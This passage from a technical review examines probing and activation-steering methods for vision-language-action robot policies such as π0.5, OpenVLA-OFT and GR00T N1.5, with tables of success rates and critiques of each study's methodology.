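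predicted change = sum over a and b of L(a, b) · z(a) · S(b)

The probe's R² for the mugs' coordinates was 0.90 to 0.98 on new episodes. A simpler probe that treated a chunk's effect as the same in every state reached 0.80 to 0.95. The improvement shows that the activations help predict how a chunk's effect depends on the situation. But the probe learned L from the simulator's results, so the information about consequences may come from L rather than from OpenVLA-OFT.

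### Object positions and failures

A probe can also act as a sensor. In *ProbeAct*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) used a nonlinear probe to read object positions from layer 8 of OpenVLA-OFT. They averaged the image tokens into a 4-by-4 grid, compressed the result and trained a four-layer network on 50,000 examples labelled with the simulator's object positions.

While the robot works, their system compares these positions with the gripper's movement. If the gripper closes on nothing, or rises while the object stays put, the system pushes the arm back and lets the policy try again. After a second failure in the same region, it keeps the gripper out of a sphere around that point. Success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 69.6% to 74.1%. The largest gain, from 31.9% to 40.3%, came when the arm started in a different pose.

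Zhang and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA-OFT perceives the objects correctly and fails only in the action head. The probe can't establish this because it reads layer 8, and the object's position could be lost or ignored in any of the 24 backbone layers that follow. A nonlinear probe trained on so many examples may also do some of the visual processing itself. One could measure the probe's contribution to the higher success rate by running the same recovery system with only the gripper's own signals.

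Yang and Mokalla used probes on π0.5's action expert to predict failed LIBERO episodes (*Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, ICML 2026 workshop). The best predictor was a probe's confidence about the robot's direction of movement. Attention to the image was also predictive, and probes for the gripper's state were weaker. Comparisons with random labels indicated that meaningful direction labels mattered. The features summarise an episode, so low confidence could partly reflect a robot that has already dropped the object. A useful warning would have to work from the first part of the episode alone.

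Success rates also matter when judging such predictors. In Grant and colleagues' tests, a probe predicted GR00T N1.5's success with 96.4% accuracy. But the model succeeded in 83.9% of its normal rollouts, so on a similar mix, always predicting success would be right about 84% of the time. For OpenVLA-OFT, they report an AUC of 0.97, a measure that isn't inflated by a high success rate. It means the probe ranks a random successful rollout above a random failed one 97% of the time.

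### When a probe's direction doesn't steer

Steering along a linear probe's direction may not change the quantity the probe predicts, even if the prediction is accurate. Suppose two entries of an activation both track the gripper's height, but the action head uses only the second. If the probe uses the first, increasing that entry raises the predicted height but does not change how the arm moves.

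Jeong and colleagues avoided this by computing the steering direction through OpenVLA-OFT's action head:

v = (∂S/∂z)ᵀ · g

The derivative measures how a small change in the activations alters the path the head outputs. The vector g, from the probe, measures how each feature of the path affects the chosen quantity in the current state. The table gives the median change, in millimetres, between pushes of −8 and +8 over 20 states.

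| Direction | Gripper height | White mug's height | Closeness of gripper to white mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed through the action head | +9.8 | +12.9 | +8.9 |
| Probe for the chunk's effect, without the head | +0.4 | +2.1 | +5.3 |
| Probe for the current value | −4.2 | −2.2 | 0.0 |
| Random | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

The direction v raised the chosen quantity steadily in 138 of 140 tests and nearly matched the best direction found using the simulator. In a 2.4-second rollout, the gripper ended 9 centimetres from the white mug when Jeong and colleagues steered towards it, 11.8 centimetres from it without steering, and 20 centimetres from it when they steered away.

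When steered towards the other mug, the robot still went for the white one along a slightly different path, so the edit changed the movement but not the goal. The edit was also applied at the last layer, where only a small network separates the activations from the commands, so it was close to editing the commands themselves.

### The smallest change that satisfies a probe

Buurmeijer and colleagues did steer successfully with probe directions, in the backbone of π0.5. Let x be the average token vector at one layer and ŷ = w · x + b the probe's reading. To bring the reading between a lower limit lo and an upper limit hi, their controller adds a vector u to every token:

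u = (hi − ŷ) · w / ‖w‖², if ŷ > hi

u = (lo − ŷ) · w / ‖w‖², if ŷ < lo

u = 0, otherwise

Adding u changes the reading by w · u. Any part of u perpendicular to w has no effect on the reading, so the shortest u that produces a given change lies along w. For example, if w = (3, 4), the reading is 0.15 and the upper limit is 0.10, then u = (−0.006, −0.008), which lowers the reading by 0.05. Adding the same u to every token is the smallest total change that shifts the average by u.

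A standard steering vector adds the same shift to every activation, including those that need no correction. The controller shifts an activation only when the probe's reading is out of range, and only far enough to bring it back. This guarantees that the reading stays in range, but doesn't guarantee how the robot behaves.

Buurmeijer and colleagues first tested steering by pushing the activations of π0 and π0-FAST along probe directions in 50 LIBERO episodes. Stronger pushes generally changed the commands more in both models, although the gripper responded less regularly. The effect was weaker in later layers, perhaps because activations there are larger, so the same push is relatively smaller.

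π0.5 then acted with the controller running. The bottle test used 100 simulated rollouts, and the other tests each used 50 rollouts on a real arm. Neuron clamping is Häon and colleagues' method.

| Desired behaviour | Unmodified | Reworded instruction | Neuron clamping | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold a full mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
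| Choose a banana over a fork for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl over a plastic one for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

In another test, the robot had to lift an object less than 10 centimetres or more than 20. The controller greatly increased compliance and kept task success high. Clipping the commands also worked well, so steering is more valuable for behaviours that are hard to express as a limit on movement, such as the choice of grasp. The controller added about 1% to computing time. Drawing up to 100 action chunks and picking the best added 583% and met the lift limits less than 10% of the time.

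The results for object choice are striking, but the probe may have learned where the objects lay rather than a concept such as "safe for a blender". Buurmeijer and colleagues trained the probes on unmodified rollouts of the same tasks, so if the banana tended to lie on one side of the table, the direction could represent that side. Swapping the objects' positions would test this. Steering in the opposite direction should also make the robot choose the fork. The baselines don't include a random push of the same size, which would show how much any disturbance shifts a choice that starts near 50%.

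### Steering towards successful rollouts

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) steers using only a few rollouts, each labelled as a success or a failure, and doesn't require choosing a quantity to steer. In models with an action expert, it edits the expert, on the theory that the backbone represents the task adequately but the expert doesn't use all the information it receives.

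Their tool is a conceptor, a matrix that keeps the directions in which activations vary a lot and shrinks the rest. If R is the covariance of the activations, I the identity matrix and k a constant that the researcher chooses, then

C = R · (R + k · I)⁻¹

In a direction with variance λ, C keeps a share λ / (λ + k). With k = 1, it keeps 90% where the variance is 9, but only 9% where the variance is 0.1.

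Miao and colleagues compute one conceptor from successes and another from failures, then combine them. If the two have the same axes and keep shares p and q along one of them, the combined matrix keeps

1 / (1/p + 1/(1 − q) − 1)

A direction with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 keeps 82%. If p and q are both 0.9, it keeps only 10%, because the direction varies as much in failures as in successes. The model then uses a mixture of the original activation and the filtered one:

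h ← (1 − β) · h + β · C(combined) · h

The table gives mean success with one filter for all denoising steps. The single direction is the average activation in successes minus the average in failures.

| Model and benchmark | Unsteered | Single direction | SAE features | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Long | 43% | 47% | 60% | 76% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-Long | 62% | 71% | 76% | 84% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 42% | 49% | 55% |
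| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 62% | 69% | 75% |

Fully trained VLAs fail too rarely on LIBERO to supply the failures COAST needs, so Miao and colleagues used early checkpoints there. The large gain for π0.5 therefore came from steering a partially trained model. The fully trained π0.5 that Grant and colleagues tested succeeded in 86% of rollouts on the same suite without steering. The GR00T result is more relevant to normal use because that model was fully trained.

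The COAST paper fitted each filter on 15 rollouts per task and reports testing it on 30 new ones. But nearly all of the per-task scores for π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 are multiples of 1/15, as they would be with 15 test rollouts. With so few rollouts, chance can easily move one task's score by 13 percentage points. The LIBERO-Long averages cover about ten tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain a 33-point gain. Chance matters more when comparing versions of COAST. Using a separate filter for each denoising step raised π0.5 to 80% on LIBERO-Long but lowered GR00T N1.5 to 71% on RoboCasa, and neither difference is large enough to settle whether the useful directions change between steps.

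Miao and colleagues say that subtracting failures consistently helps, but on RoboCasa a filter fitted only on successes brought π0.5 to 56%, above the 55% in the table.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from directions linked to success. The filter can only shrink activations. Because R measures variation around the average, the filter also shrinks much of what all rollouts have in common, which makes the contributions of later layers relatively larger. Testing a filter with the same strengths along random directions would separate this general effect from the effect of the success-linked directions.

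On a real robot arm, COAST raised π0.5's average success by about 40 percentage points over three tasks, with 15 trials each. Filters taken from one task and applied to another helped more when the two tasks' failures were similar inside the model. Some of the published gains are impossible as stated. Miao and colleagues report that another task's filter added 67 points on a task with 80% success before steering. Those trials must have had a different baseline, so they can't show whether a borrowed filter works as well as a task's own.

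### Restoring a missing goal

The goal-restoring edits mentioned earlier tested whether a change to the backbone could replace the instruction. Grant and colleagues gave each model a filler string of function words with as many tokens as the real instruction, in a scene that allowed several goals. Then they edited one layer, using averages from three rollouts with the real instruction and three with the filler. With d(i) as the average difference between the two at position i, the edits were

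patch: h(i) ← average of h(i) with the real instruction

position-wise: h(i) ← h(i) + d(i)

one direction: h(i) ← h(i) + ρ · ‖h(i)‖ · d̄ / ‖d̄‖

where d̄ is the average of d(i) over the positions and ρ sets the strength. The table counts rollouts that completed the intended task. A dash means that Grant and colleagues give no result.

| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
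|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 | 46 of 50 | 86 of 90 | 91 of 100 | 30 of 30 |
| Filler, no edit | 12 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 90 | 3 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| Patch | 137 of 150 | 44 of 50 | – | – | – |
| Position-wise edit | – | 26 of 50 | 50 of 90 | 93 of 100 | 8 of 30 |
| One direction | 113 of 150 | 0 of 150 | – | – | – |
| Random edit of the same size | 6 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 3 of 90 | 10 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
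| Edit from another task | 2 of 150 | 1 of 150 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 |

In four models, random edits of the same size did little, so the size of the edit can't explain the effect. Repairing the damage done by an unfamiliar prompt can't alone explain it either, because an edit from another task should also repair that damage, yet it almost never led to the intended task. Counting how often it led to the other task would strengthen the case.

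The edits come from rollouts in the same scene, so they only restore a goal that the policy could already carry out there. If the averages cover whole rollouts, they may also contain information about the arm's path. Because the filler names no goal, the experiment doesn't show whether an edit could override a real instruction.

### Why a recipe may not carry over

π0.5 and SmolVLA are both layer-coupled expert models, yet one shared direction worked on π0.5 and failed on SmolVLA at every strength. SmolVLA seems to store the goal differently at each position. If one position needs a change of +d and the next needs −d, their average is zero. The same averaging reduced X-VLA's successes from 50 to 14 of 90, and GR00T N1.5's from 93 to 24 of 100. Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller adds one vector to every token, so it may work less well for choosing goals in these three models than it did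 in π0.5. Some caution is needed with SmolVLA, because its tests used five tasks from the Object suite while the other models did tasks from the Goal suite.

Attention patterns explain some of the other differences. X-VLA's encoder mixes the instruction into the image tokens before the action transformer starts, so Grant and colleagues had to edit the whole encoded block.

In π0.5, the instruction also spreads into the image positions, but gradually. Edits to the instruction positions worked at layers 2 and 5, although an earlier pilot at layers 9 and 13 had found no effect. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that π0.5 could succeed on the Goal suite even when its action tokens couldn't attend to any text. By layer 9, much of the instruction may already have left the edited positions. Testing only the later layers would have wrongly suggested that π0.5 doesn't respond to these edits.

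OpenVLA-OFT's failure could have a similar cause. Grant and colleagues report results for two layers, 4 and 12, with three rollouts per task for each edit. On the eight tasks that never succeeded with the filler, the position-wise edit succeeded in 2 of 24 rollouts, while the real instruction succeeded in all 24. The small number of rollouts alone can't explain the edit's low success rate, since 2 of 24 is consistent with a true rate of at most about 26%, well below the rates in the other four models. The edit also covered the whole sequence, including the image positions.

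The form of the edit is a more plausible reason. OpenVLA-OFT mixes image and instruction throughout a single stack, so the right change at an image position may depend on the current camera image, and averaging over several rollouts would blur that change. OpenVLA-OFT did respond when Jeong and colleagues recomputed their direction for every new state, although they changed its movement and not its goal. Copying in the full activations from a run with the real instruction and the same camera image, one layer at a time, would show whether any single layer can restore the goal.
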